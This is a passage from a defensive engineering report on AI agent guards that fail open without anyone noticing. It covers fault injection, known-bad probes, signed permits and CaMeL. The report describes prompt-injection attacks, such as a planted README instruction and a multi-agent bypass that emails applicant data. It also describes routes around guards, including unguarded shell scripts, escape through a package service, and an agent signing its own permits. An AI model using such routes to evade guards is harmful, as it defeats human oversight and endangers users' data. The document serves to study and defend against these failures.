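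The critics are probably right that publication lowers *p* against a skilled attacker, but it shouldn't affect how well the classifier catches accidents. Whether *k* also rises is a guess, since nobody in the article had measured how companies behave after installing the classifier. The critics also leave out that publication lets a buyer attack the classifier as hard as they like before relying on it, which is difficult with a guard that a vendor keeps secret.

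### When reassurance is worth having

Schneier has also partly defended security theatre. In his 2007 essay, he describes a hospital that put electronic tags on newborn babies to prevent abduction. The risk was about one in 375,000, so the tags could prevent very little, but they helped parents relax when staff took a baby away for tests. He argues that reassurance has value when people are more afraid than the risk warrants, because it brings the feeling of security closer to the reality. He adds that theatre is usually a bad trade-off, and that politicians and companies more often use it to avoid the work of making people safer.

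This defence doesn't fit most users of coding agents, who show little sign of excessive fear. They approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Reassuring these users would widen the gap between how safe they feel and how safe they are.

A guard that only reassures people is easier to justify where the risk is small but keeps people from using a helpful tool. Suppose a shop refuses to use a chatbot that can only answer questions about opening hours. Schulhoff argues that such a chatbot can do almost no damage that a user couldn't do elsewhere. If the expected harm is $50 a year and a useless filter doubles it, the shop loses only another $50, and the chatbot may save far more in staff time. But the shop's supplier could achieve the same result by truthfully explaining why the risk is small.

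False reassurance also persists after it stops being harmless. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a report of one of his talks, records an audience member's objection that people still feel safe after the danger has grown, and so underestimate it. The risk from a chatbot can change in an afternoon, much faster than the risk of newborn abduction. If the shop later lets its chatbot read customers' emails and issue refunds, the staff may still assume the filter makes it safe.

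## Finding out that a guard has stopped working

People rarely learn from ordinary use that a guard has broken. If the agent attempts nothing forbidden on a given day, the log contains zero denials whether the guard is working or is broken and allows everything.

A long period without denials is some evidence of a fault, but how long it must be depends on how often the guard has something to stop. Suppose the coding agent attempts one forbidden tool call a day on average, at random times, and its guard stops 95% of them. The chance that a working guard goes *t* days without a denial is e^(−0.95*t*), which falls to 5% after about three days. If the agent attempts only one forbidden call a month, the chance takes about 95 days to fall to 5%.

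Wrong denials can make a failure easier to notice. If a guard wrongly denies about 200 harmless calls a day, as in the earlier example, an alert would catch a sudden drop to zero. A more accurate guard produces fewer wrong denials, so their absence is weaker evidence of a failure. With either guard, a fault on one rarely used route would barely change the total. An operator who wants to find failures sooner has to test the guard deliberately.

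### Breaking the guard before release

Fault injection means making a component fail on purpose to see what the rest of the system does. For the coding agent's guard, a good test is a call that the policy allows, such as creating an empty file inside the project. The tester first runs the call with everything working to confirm that the file appears, then repeats it with a fault. If the file doesn't appear the second time, the fault must have stopped the call. A forbidden call would be less informative, because the guard might have recovered and denied it as usual.

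| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Delay the guard model's reply past the time limit | No file; the log records a timeout, not an "allow" |
| Malformed reply | Replace the reply with empty text, then a refusal, then a paragraph that contains the word "allow" | No file in any of the three cases |
| Missing policy | Remove the policy before starting the agent | The harness refuses to start or blocks every call, and never asks the model to apply an empty policy |
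| Expired key | Give the harness an expired key for the guard model's service | No file; an immediate alert, because the fault will not clear by itself |
| Full queue | Fill the queue of calls waiting for a verdict | The new call waits or the harness refuses it; it never runs unchecked |

These results apply if the operator wants the guard to fail closed. An operator who chooses to allow calls during an outage would expect the file to appear in the timeout test, along with a record that nobody checked the call. In either case, the tester has to run the whole program. Testing one function at a time would miss a fault like the one in Gemini CLI, where the enforcer turns errors into approvals before the later guards can react. After each test, the tester should remove the fault and send one harmless call and one forbidden call to confirm that the guard has recovered.

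Research on ordinary software suggests that such tests are worth running. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost normal access. In 44 of these (92%), the software detected an error that need not have been fatal but handled it wrongly.

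In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the program ignored the error, usually after writing it to a log. In one case, the database HBase was splitting a table that had grown too large. It removed the record of the old section, then failed to create the new ones. The error handler only logged the failure, and users lost their data.

Simple tests would have caught the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, the mistake was visible to anyone who read the error-handling code, and in another 23%, any test that ran that code would have exposed it. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from each piece of error-handling code and working backwards to a test that reaches it. For the guard sketched earlier, which allows the call in six failure cases, this means at least six tests.

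The 58% is not an estimate for AI guards. The study relied on failures that users had reported, and users have little reason to report a guard that fails open, because their work continues. The study also produced Aspirator, a program that searches for three obvious mistakes, including error-handling code that is empty or only writes to a log. It found 121 new bugs in nine systems. But code that returns "allow" on an error is not empty, so Aspirator's rules would miss it. A similar tool for guards would need a rule for permissive defaults.

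### Fault injection in AI agents

Recent work has applied fault injection to AI agents, though mostly to their tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) defines 12 kinds of tool fault, including an empty reply that arrives without an error. An agent passes that test only if it treats the reply as missing information rather than a negative result. The same rule would suit a system that reads a guard's replies, since an empty reply doesn't mean the guard found no violation.

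In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent applications and gave the resulting logs to five language models to diagnose. For one kind of fault, a guard fault, they overrode the guard's verdict so that the log recorded a pass.

Each model listed the three faults it rated most likely. No model listed the override in more than one of 25 cases, and the models usually reported that nothing had gone wrong. Each model recognised a failed tool, which leaves an explicit error in the log, in at least 23 of 25 cases. Three of the models also received a log of the same task without the fault, for comparison, but did no better at finding the override.

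Zhang and colleagues describe the requests in these cases as policy violations in one place and as benign in another. If they were benign, a working guard would have passed them too, and the logs contained nothing for the models to find. The low scores may therefore be a poor measure of the models' skill. But they support the more basic point that nobody can tell a false pass from a real one without knowing what the verdict should have been.

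### Testing again after every change

A guard that passed its tests before release can stop working after an update. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) describes a test for updates to the software that connects a guard to the rest of the program. The tester puts a harmless marker only in the part of the data that the update changed, such as a new message field. The tester then checks separately whether the guard received the marker and whether the program acted on the guard's finding.

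Checking that a guard detects forbidden text is separate from checking that it blocks the text, because either step can fail alone. In the guard library NeMo Guardrails, a detector matched a forbidden pattern, but the library had no step that used the match to block the text, so the text went through. A test of the detector alone would have passed and missed this fault.

Liao confirmed 18 such failures across 11 projects by running the code from before and after a public repair. In 14 of them, the fault affected an action such as blocking or redacting. Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce, so the study doesn't show how common such failures are. It also doesn't show that any of these guards had worked earlier, and some may have been broken from the start.

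A guard's behavior can also change when its code and settings stay the same. Some guards are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The operator sets a threshold, for example so that the guard flags 1% of harmless prompts. If the vendor updates the language model, the activations change but the guard still uses the old threshold.

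In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested what happens when a model is updated but its guard is not. They made 18 comparisons covering 16 updates of public models. The share of harmless prompts that the guard flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the guard still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well, so checking its ranking would not have revealed the problem.

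Re-scoring stored harmless prompts worked much better than a check based on ranking. In the first phase of the study, across the models' layers, re-scoring flagged 91.8% of the changes that doubled or halved the rate, while the ranking check flagged 1.9%. Re-scoring also raised a false alarm on about 10% of the smaller changes.

Harmless prompts can't show whether the guard still catches harmful ones, though. When Shire and Kim let an attacker control the update, the attacker reduced detection of one of the three targeted categories of harm in three of five runs. Neither check detected the drop. A test with known harmful prompts from all three categories did, but the researchers added it after the main results were in.

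### Known-bad probes and missing verdicts

A known-bad probe is a harmless test item that a working guard must deny. The coding agent's operator could put an empty file in a decoy folder outside the project, then every five minutes send the harness a tool call to delete it. If the guard has failed completely, the call deletes the file and the operator learns of the problem within five minutes. The operator also needs a known-good probe, such as creating a temporary file in the project, because a guard that blocked everything would pass the first test.

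The probe has to be easy for the guard to judge. At one every five minutes, the operator sends 288 probes a day. If the guard missed 5% of them, as it does with other forbidden calls, the misses would set off about 14 alarms a day even when the guard was working normally, and people would soon ignore them. Harder probes can still show whether the guard's judgement is getting worse, but the operator should track the miss rate over time instead of raising an alarm at each miss.

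An alert on missing verdicts can cover every call, whereas probes only sample the guard's behaviour. The harness counts the calls it runs and the valid verdicts it receives, and alerts the operator if the numbers differ. This works only if the harness records an error as "no valid verdict". If it records errors as "allow", the numbers will match throughout an outage.

A guard also can't be relied on to report that it has stopped working. *Muslim* (2026) describes a voice assistant whose agent can go silent while its website keeps responding normally, so checking the website doesn't detect the failure. The developers made the agent send a regular signal to a separate monitor, which treats a late signal as an outage. The agent suppresses some errors to keep a conversation going, and the signal continues when it does, so the developers report errors separately. Similarly, a guard that allows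 every call could keep sending its signal on time.

How soon an operator learns of a fault also depends on the alert rule. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a program that runs agents and tests each input for signs of a hijack. The program treats an error in the test as an inconclusive result and warns the operator after three errors in a row. This rule catches a complete outage quickly but is slow to catch an intermittent fault. If 10% of tests fail at random, the warning comes after about 1,110 inputs on average, and about 111 of those inputs will have gone untested. An alert for more than five failures in 100 would usually catch the fault much sooner.

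### Matching actions to decisions

An operator can detect more kinds of failure by comparing the guard's records with what happened. Every executed action should have one decision record, and every denied action should have had no effect.

| Guard's record | Did the action take effect? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | Normal operation, if the verdict was right |
| Allow | No | The action failed for another reason |
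| Deny | No | The guard worked |
| Deny | Yes | The harness ignored the verdict |
| No valid verdict | Yes | The guard failed open |
| No record | Yes | The action bypassed the guard, or the record was lost |

To make the comparison, the operator needs to know which decision belongs to which action. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recording each tool call with its arguments, permission checks, policy decisions and errors, along with the model and policy versions. The versions help show when a fault began, so if unmatched actions first appear under one policy version, the operator can start by checking that version.

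Evidence of what happened should come from outside the guard and the harness, since either may be broken. Toyoda and colleagues, who found many routes around common guards in their guardscope measurements, devised a strict procedure for gathering such evidence.

1. The test program starts the agent and its guard, then sends an action that the policy must deny. The measurement begins only when the guard has refused the action and the record of the denial has arrived. Without this step, a guard that was still starting up would look like one that actions can bypass.
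2. The test program runs a fixed list of actions. Each call carries an identifier, which the guard has to copy into its decision record, so a made-up identifier stands out.
3. A separate sensor records what happens in the kernel. The researchers treat this record as the truth and the guard's records as claims.
4. The test program compares the two. A denial counts only if the kernel record shows no trace of the action's effect. Tool calls or other checked actions with no matching record count as findings, and nobody may dismiss them as noise.

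The third and fourth steps would have exposed the fault in skyvern, whose policy engine denied clicks that the browser then carried out. If the kernel sensor isn't running, guardscope labels all its results "self-reported and unverified".

This procedure is harder to apply to an agent in daily use. The researchers replayed 15 known actions, so they knew which files and addresses to look for. An agent's everyday actions vary, and the kernel record doesn't link them to tool calls. An operator could start by matching only the effects that matter most, such as deletions outside the project. The sensor can also fail, so guardscope requires a report on the sensor's health for every run.

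### How long a broken guard goes unnoticed

The time a guard spends broken depends on how often it fails and how often somebody tests it. Suppose it fails at random at a constant rate λ, and the operator tests it at intervals of length τ, finds any fault and repairs it immediately. If the guard fails at time *t* after a test, it stays broken for τ − *t*. The average broken time per interval is

∫₀^τ λe^(−λ*t*) (τ − *t*) d*t* = τ − (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ.

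Dividing by τ gives the share of time without protection:

*U* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ).

When λτ is small, e^(−λτ) is close to 1 − λτ + (λτ)²/2, so *U* is about λτ/2. The factor of 1/2 arises because a rare failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests.

If the guard fails once every 200 days on average and the operator tests it every 90 days, then λτ = 0.45 and *U* = 19.5%. If the guard stops 95% of forbidden calls while it is working, it stops 0.95 × 0.805 = 76.5% over the whole period. A 90-day gap is realistic, since Anthropic took at least 84 days to find the open internet connection in its tests.

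| Time between tests | Share of time unprotected | Unprotected time per year | Forbidden calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 19.5% | 71 days | 76.5% |
| 30 days | 7.1% | 26 days | 88.2% |
| 7 days | 1.7% | 6 days | 93.4% |
| 1 day | 0.25% | 22 hours | 94.8% |
| 1 hour | 0.01% | 55 minutes | 95.0% |

Testing weekly instead of quarterly adds almost 17 percentage points. That is far more than a better guard model could add, since even a perfect one would stop only 80.5% with quarterly tests. Testing hourly instead of daily adds very little, and at that point repair time matters more. If a repair takes two days, the guard is broken about 1% of the time even when the operator finds every fault within an hour, unless the harness stops the agent until the guard works again.

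The constant failure rate is a simplification, because many of the faults in this report began with an update, a changed setting or an expired key. A test right after each change is therefore more useful than one at a random time. The formula also assumes that a single test finds the fault, but one test may miss a fault that affects only some calls.

If a fault affects 1% of traffic, a randomly chosen probe misses it 99% of the time. The number of independent probes needed to find it with 95% probability satisfies

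0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 probes.

Sending 299 probes at one every five minutes takes about 25 hours. But the calculation works only if the probes vary as much as the real traffic. Sending the same short deletion command 299 times will never reveal that long commands time out. An operator who knows the likely weak points can do much better by choosing one probe for each route, reply format and length of command.

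### The backup switch at Buncefield

The formula also assumes that a test leaves the guard in working order. At the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, a safety switch passed its tests and was left disabled afterwards, according to the official investigation, *Buncefield* (2011). The investigation was by the Competent Authority, the two British regulators responsible for preventing major industrial accidents.

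On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a large tank with petrol. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck, so the alarms that depended on its reading didn't sound. An independent switch near the top of the tank should have sounded another alarm and closed the valves, but it didn't work. Petrol began to overflow at 05:37 and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded just after 06:01. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

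Workers tested the switch by raising a lever, which set off the alarm circuit without any petrol reaching the top of the tank. They were then supposed to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch was disabled. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it. After the periodic tests, they left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

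Repeating the test would probably not have revealed the fault, because raising the lever took it out of the disabled position. The switch could therefore have passed every test and been useless between tests. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes that maintenance tests indicated the switch worked, while operating staff said it didn't. The Competent Authority concluded that the switch's design, installation and maintenance "gave a false sense of security".

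The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months and the backup switch was often inoperable, so each safeguard's faults increased reliance on the other. Managers didn't consider the two problems together, partly because staff often cleared a stuck gauge without recording the fault.

Comparing the gauge's reading with an independent record of fuel flowing into the tank might have revealed the stuck gauge in time, because the level should rise as fuel flows in. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm if the flow and level disagreed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre writes that a similar function was already installed, but that it appeared not to be set up correctly for this tank and that operators hadn't been using it as intended.

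The control screen also had an emergency stop button that nobody had connected. Several supervisors didn't know this, and the contractor had never tested the button. Auditors had visited the site but checked only whether safety systems existed, not whether they worked. The courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

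A developer could make the same mistake with the coding agent's guard. They might switch the harness to observe-only mode before a test, so that probes don't interrupt anyone, and confirm that the guard detects every forbidden call. If they forget to switch blocking back on, the test leaves the guard disabled, and the next test in the same mode will still pass. A final probe under the normal settings would catch this.

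### How probes mislead

The lever at Buncefield tested the alarm circuit but not whether rising petrol would trigger it. A probe of an AI guard can also skip part of the path that real inputs take, depending on where the tester sends it and what they check.

| Where the tester sends the probe | What they check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the guard model | The model's reply | Calls that never reach the guard, misread replies and ignored verdicts |
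| To the harness's guard function | The verdict | Calls that never reach the guard and ignored verdicts |
| To the harness, as a tool call | Whether the decoy file survives | Faults in how the harness reads the agent's replies |
| To the agent, as a request | Whether the decoy file survives | A broken guard, if the agent declines to make the call |

The last method covers the most steps, but it can give false reassurance. A well-trained agent may refuse to delete the file, which then survives even though the guard has stopped working. The tester therefore has to check that the guard itself recorded a denial, as well as that the file is still there. The agent's explanation isn't enough to show that the guard worked. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) examines cases where an agent cites safety as its reason for refusing when the actual cause is a broken tool. To create these cases, the researchers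 replaced tools' results with empty or incomplete data and an ordinary success code.

Probes also mislead when the system treats them differently from real traffic. A developer tired of alarms from one failing probe might add a rule that denies its exact text, and the probe would then pass whether or not the guard model is running. A cache of earlier verdicts would have the same effect, as would a label that marks probes as test traffic, if the harness sends labelled calls to a separate copy of the guard. *Springdrift* avoids fixed text by generating new random tokens for each request. The coding agent's operator could give the decoy a new name and location each time, and keep the list of probes from the people who tune the guard.

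A probe can also be too easy. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which describes a system that develops software largely by itself, planted false reports to test the system's quality checks. In all 163 rounds, the checks caught every obvious fake, such as an investment yield of 999,999%. But in the first round, they caught only 33% of reports that were out of date or otherwise subtly wrong, and 67% of those that mixed real data with false conclusions.

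Both figures later rose to 100% as the developers added more checks. That may be a real improvement, but the developers could also have fitted the checks to the planted reports, so new reports would be a better test. The samples were also small, with five reports in each of the harder groups, and it is unclear how five reports could give 33% or 67% if the checks judged each one once.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends measuring the share of faults the probes detect and their false alarms. Fault injection is a direct way to do this. With the agent restricted to a test folder, the operator can switch off the guard, corrupt its replies or disconnect one route, then time how long an alert takes to reach somebody who can stop the agent.

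## Building guards that cannot be bypassed silently

Many silent failures come from the code around a guard model, which developers can repair with ordinary programming. Weng and colleagues used code patches to stop all 38 of the exploits they had triggered. The coding agent's guard, as first sketched, needs several such repairs because it returns "allow" whenever its check breaks, and nothing forces the harness to call it. The versions below change one thing at a time, and each change removes a different failure.

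### Rebuilding the coding agent's guard

#### A separate value for errors

The new version keeps breakdowns apart from approvals by returning one of three values.

```
function guard(call):                      # returns ALLOW, DENY or ERROR
    policy = policies.get(call.tool)
    if policy is missing or empty:
        return ERROR("no policy")
    try:
        reply = ask_model(policy, call, timeout = 5 seconds)
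    except AnyError as problem:
        return ERROR(problem)
    if reply is exactly "allow":
        return ALLOW
    if reply is exactly "deny":
        return DENY
    return ERROR("unreadable reply")
```

The function no longer treats an outage as approval. It also accepts only one exact word as approval, so it rejects a refusal or a stray paragraph, whereas STORM's topic check counts either as approval.

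#### "Deny" as the starting value

If the harness blocks only on `DENY`, an error value from the guard won't stop the action. The harness should refuse by default and proceed only on an explicit `ALLOW`.

```
function handle(call):
    decision = DENY
    try:
        if guard(call) is ALLOW:
            decision = ALLOW
    except AnyError as problem:
        alert("the guard crashed", problem)
    if decision is ALLOW:
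        run(call)
```

This handles failures that nobody anticipated. If `guard` crashes outside its own error handling, for example while looking up the policy, the decision is still `DENY`. The same is true if a colleague later adds a fourth verdict, `ASK_USER`, and forgets to update the harness. Somebody notices the problem because the affected calls stop working.

#### Errors passed upward unchanged

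Suppose the developer adds a plain rule that rejects deletions outside the project and runs it before the guard model. The code that combines the two verdicts must not convert an error into any other result. Gemini CLI's enforcer makes this mistake when it passes later guards an approval in place of an error.

```
function check_all(call):
    if checks is empty:
        return ERROR("no checks configured")
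    for each check in checks:
        verdict = check(call)
        if verdict is not ALLOW:
            return verdict                 # DENY stays DENY, ERROR stays ERROR
    return ALLOW
```

Without the test for an empty list, a settings mistake that removed every check would let every call through. The harness now calls `check_all` instead of `guard`, and only the harness determines what happens after an error. Normally it should block the call and alert someone. An operator who wants file reads to continue during an outage can allow them in the harness, and the log can record those calls as unchecked instead of approved.

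#### A permit for every execution

Another part of the program could still call `run` directly, or ignore the decision as skyvern's click code did. The code that carries out an action can prevent this by requiring a permit that only a successful check can issue.

```
function authorise(call):
    verdict = check_all(call)
    if verdict is ALLOW:
        return new_permit()
    report(verdict)
    return nothing

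function execute(call, permit):
    if permit is not valid:
        refuse
    run(call)
```

If a programmer forgets the check, the call now fails visibly because it has no permit. This works only if `execute` is the sole way to run a tool.

Code has to verify the permit, because a model can ignore an instruction to get one. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested four models with a forged record in their context. Three attempted the forbidden call in at least 99.4% of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A check outside the model rejected every call without a valid token.

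#### A permit for one exact action

A permit has to name the action that the guard approved. Otherwise, a program could obtain a permit to delete a temporary file and use it to delete a photograph. This could happen without an attacker if the harness handled two calls at once and mixed up their permits.

```
function authorise(call):
    exact = resolve(call)                  # follow links, include script contents
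    verdict = check_all(exact)
    if verdict is not ALLOW:
        report(verdict)
        return nothing
    return sign(secret_key, exact, policy_version, expiry, one_time_number)

function execute(call, permit):
    if the signature is wrong, or the permit is expired or used:
        refuse
    if permit.policy_version is not the current version:
        refuse
    if resolve(call) differs from permit.exact:
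        refuse
    mark permit as used
    run(permit.exact)
```

The signature is a code that only a program with the secret key can produce, so the agent can't forge a permit or alter one. `resolve` follows links and includes the contents of scripts, because comparing the arguments as text would miss a link to the photo folder or a script that somebody edited after the check.

Several recent designs issue permits of this kind. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules, matches each permit to one operation and its exact arguments. Each permit can be used only once, even if the tool fails, so a retry needs a new approval. The paper includes a proof that no protected call runs without a matching, unused permit.

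*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) deals with web pages that change a payment after a person has approved it. A page can show a harmless recipient, then rewrite a hidden field as the browser submits the form. The design records the recipient and amount at approval and compares them with the outgoing request. If either differs, it aborts the payment and asks for approval again.

*CONTINUITY* (2026) notes that a permit can also go stale if an administrator changes a policy or revokes access after the guard issues it, so the program that carries out the action has to check the current state again. Even then, a link could change between the final comparison and the deletion. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires one trusted transaction to verify the permit, mark it as used and carry out the action. That is feasible for a database but harder for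 an ordinary file system or an outside company's service.

### A three-valued verdict in published code

Zeph, an open-source AI agent, has a guard that separates errors from approvals. Version 0.20.2 of its `zeph-sanitizer` library uses a model to check whether a text contains instructions meant to manipulate the agent, and returns `Safe`, `Flagged` or `Error`. A timeout or a failed request produces `Error`.

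The `action` setting determines what should happen to flagged text, and `fail_strategy` determines what should happen after an error. The library's `should_block()` function returns true only for flagged text when `action` is "block". It returns false for an error under either strategy, as one of the library's own tests confirms. The calling program must also recognise the error and call `error_should_block()`.

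| Guard's result | Setting | Program checks only `should_block()` | Program also handles errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Error` | `fail_strategy`: closed | text goes through | program blocks the text |
| `Error` | `fail_strategy`: open | text goes through | text goes through |
| `Flagged` | `action`: block | program blocks the text | program blocks the text |
| `Flagged` | `action`: warn | text goes through | text goes through |

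The first row is the dangerous one because an operator could set the guard to fail closed, and the program would still fail open if its programmer missed the second function. The library's comments tell programmers to use both. Combining the two with a simple "or" doesn't work, because `error_should_block()` reports the setting regardless of the verdict. Under "closed", the program would block safe text as well, though somebody would notice that. A single function that took the verdict and both settings and returned "block" or "proceed" would avoid both mistakes.

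According to a comment at the top of the file, `fail_strategy` governs replies in the wrong format, but the code marks them as `Flagged`, so `action` governs them instead. If an operator sets `action` to "warn" and `fail_strategy` to "closed", a reply in the wrong format lets the text through.

The library fails closed on errors by default, which is the cautious choice. But the guard itself is off by default, and operators must enable scanning of tool output separately. The guard also reads only the first 4,096 characters of a text, so a `Safe` result may apply only to the beginning. The default time limit is half a second, and ordinary test runs skip both timeout tests.

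### Removing powers instead of checking them

Permits protect only actions that go through `execute`. If the coding agent is allowed to run shell commands, it can start a script that deletes photographs without asking for a permit. *CONTINUITY* includes a test in which an action takes effect by an unguarded route while every cryptographic check on the normal route still works.

Running the agent under a user account that can write only to the project folder closes many such routes at once, including the script's. However, a tool server that runs under the developer's own account still has the developer's access to the photographs.

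Another option is to withhold tools the model doesn't need. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) filters the list of tools according to the user's request. The filter can only narrow existing permissions, and an ambiguous request can't authorise immediate action. If a developer asks the agent to explain some code, the agent would get no tool for deleting files. The filter offers little protection when the developer asks the agent to free disk space, since that job requires deletion.

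An agent that has no network route can't upload files, whatever a model writes. But many agents need some access, and on OpenAI's test machines a single internal package service was enough to get out. When an agent must use an outside service, it helps to keep the credentials separate from the agent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a broker that keeps passwords and keys off the agent's machine, so an agent that got around the guard would reach the service without a key.

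The guard should also run outside the agent's process, preferably under another account or on another machine. Otherwise the agent could read the secret key and sign its own permits, or edit the settings file that lists the checks.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that an external check of this kind takes a median of 53 milliseconds, which adds about nine minutes of waiting a day at 10,000 calls. Uchibeke also offered attackers a $5,000 bounty to talk an agent into breaking its rules. They fooled the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. The comparison shows that code can stop an attack even when the model is fooled, but not how much legitimate work the restrictive policy would have blocked.

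### How many rules simple code can enforce

The folder rule for the coding agent is easy to write as code, but many policies are vaguer. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies how many real requirements a program can enforce without asking a model. The paper calls such checks symbolic guardrails. A typical one confirms that an airline ticket belongs to the customer before an agent cancels it.

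Of 80 benchmarks that test how safely agents behave, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. A developer can't turn such a goal into code until somebody decides what it covers.

The researchers then examined the requirements for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). For 88 of them, a simple measure was enough, such as checking a tool's arguments or requiring the user's confirmation. The other five needed the program to track the order of events or the flow of data.

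The 74% figure varies by agent. It was 86% for the airline and in-car agents together (59 of 69) but 60% for the medical agent (34 of 57), whose requirements a language model wrote for the study. The researchers left out general-purpose agents, which in their grouping include coding agents, because the benchmarks for them had no suitable rules. A control in the kernel could enforce only 45% of the instructions for coding agents that Zheng and colleagues collected.

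Four kinds of requirement resisted simple code:

- rules about tone or style
- rules against inventing information
- instructions to follow a procedure in a set order
- rules that depend on common sense.

Developers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. For example, the airline agent is allowed to offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block the compensation tool until the customer types exactly "compensation", but customers who phrased the request differently would be refused.

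Hong and colleagues also ran the agents with the rules only in the prompt, and again with the rules enforced in code as well.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

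With the rules in code, violations fell to zero. This result was guaranteed because the researchers used the same checks to detect violations and to block them. Any violation that the checks missed would not be counted under either condition.

Agents completed more tasks with the guards in every comparison, although people commonly expect guards to get in the way. The differences for the airline agent were small enough to be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that completion rose because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the rule and can try a permitted alternative. Part of the gain may come from how the airline test scores tasks, since some of its simulated customers ask for things the policy forbids. The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer models may break fewer rules, but keeping the checks has little downside.

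### CaMeL

A rule about folders can't stop an agent from following instructions planted in a file. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which prevents the text an agent reads from adding steps to its plan.

CaMeL uses two models. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program before it has read any outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Suppose the developer asks the coding agent to delete the temporary folders listed in a project's README file. The planning model might write this:

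```
readme  = read_file("README")
folders = quarantined_model("List the temporary folders named here", readme)
for each folder in folders:
    delete(folder)
```

An instruction planted in the README to upload the developer's passwords has no effect, because the program contains no upload step. But the planted text could still get the photo folder deleted by listing it as temporary. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from. A policy can then block the deletion of any folder outside the project if the folder's name came from a file.

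#### How much protection it gives, and at what cost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested the design with five models, each in 949 runs with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the difference. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, so these low rates could rise considerably if attackers adapted to the newer models.

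The protection makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because CaMeL made the plan too early. To free disk space, for example, an agent usually has to see what is taking up space before deciding what to delete, but CaMeL's planning model must plan for every possibility beforehand.

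Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite the original result of 67% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for planted instructions. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports only 30% for CaMeL on the same benchmark, with no successful attacks. One possible reason is that the planning model has to write code to handle each tool's output before that output exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of every tool's output to get reasonable results.

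CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a typical AgentDojo task took 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports 1.6 times the input and 35 times the output. The extra model calls for 17 tasks cost $5.40, or about 32 cents a task, which is low for making a payment but high for renaming a file.

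#### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. One queried a database, another sent messages, and a coordinating agent gave them both instructions. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent treated the summary as untrusted data, but inserted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and sent the email.

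The researchers' fix resembles a permit tied to exact arguments. One agent sends another a trusted instruction and passes any outside data separately, where the second agent's planning model can't read it. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. With this change, no attack succeeded in their tests, and task success fell by only another 3.2 points on average.

Some weaknesses remain even with one agent. Outside text can still influence which branch of the plan the program takes. The interpreter can also miss indirect influences and wrongly label a value as trusted, in which case the guard itself fails silently. Tallam and Miller of SentinelAI add that CaMeL trusts the user's own request and needs a policy for each tool, and that these policies become hard to maintain with hundreds of tools.

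### Whether layers add up

Developers often respond to imperfect guards by adding another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the standard reasoning that several protections can make failure much less likely than any one alone. But the size of that reduction depends on whether the protections fail independently.

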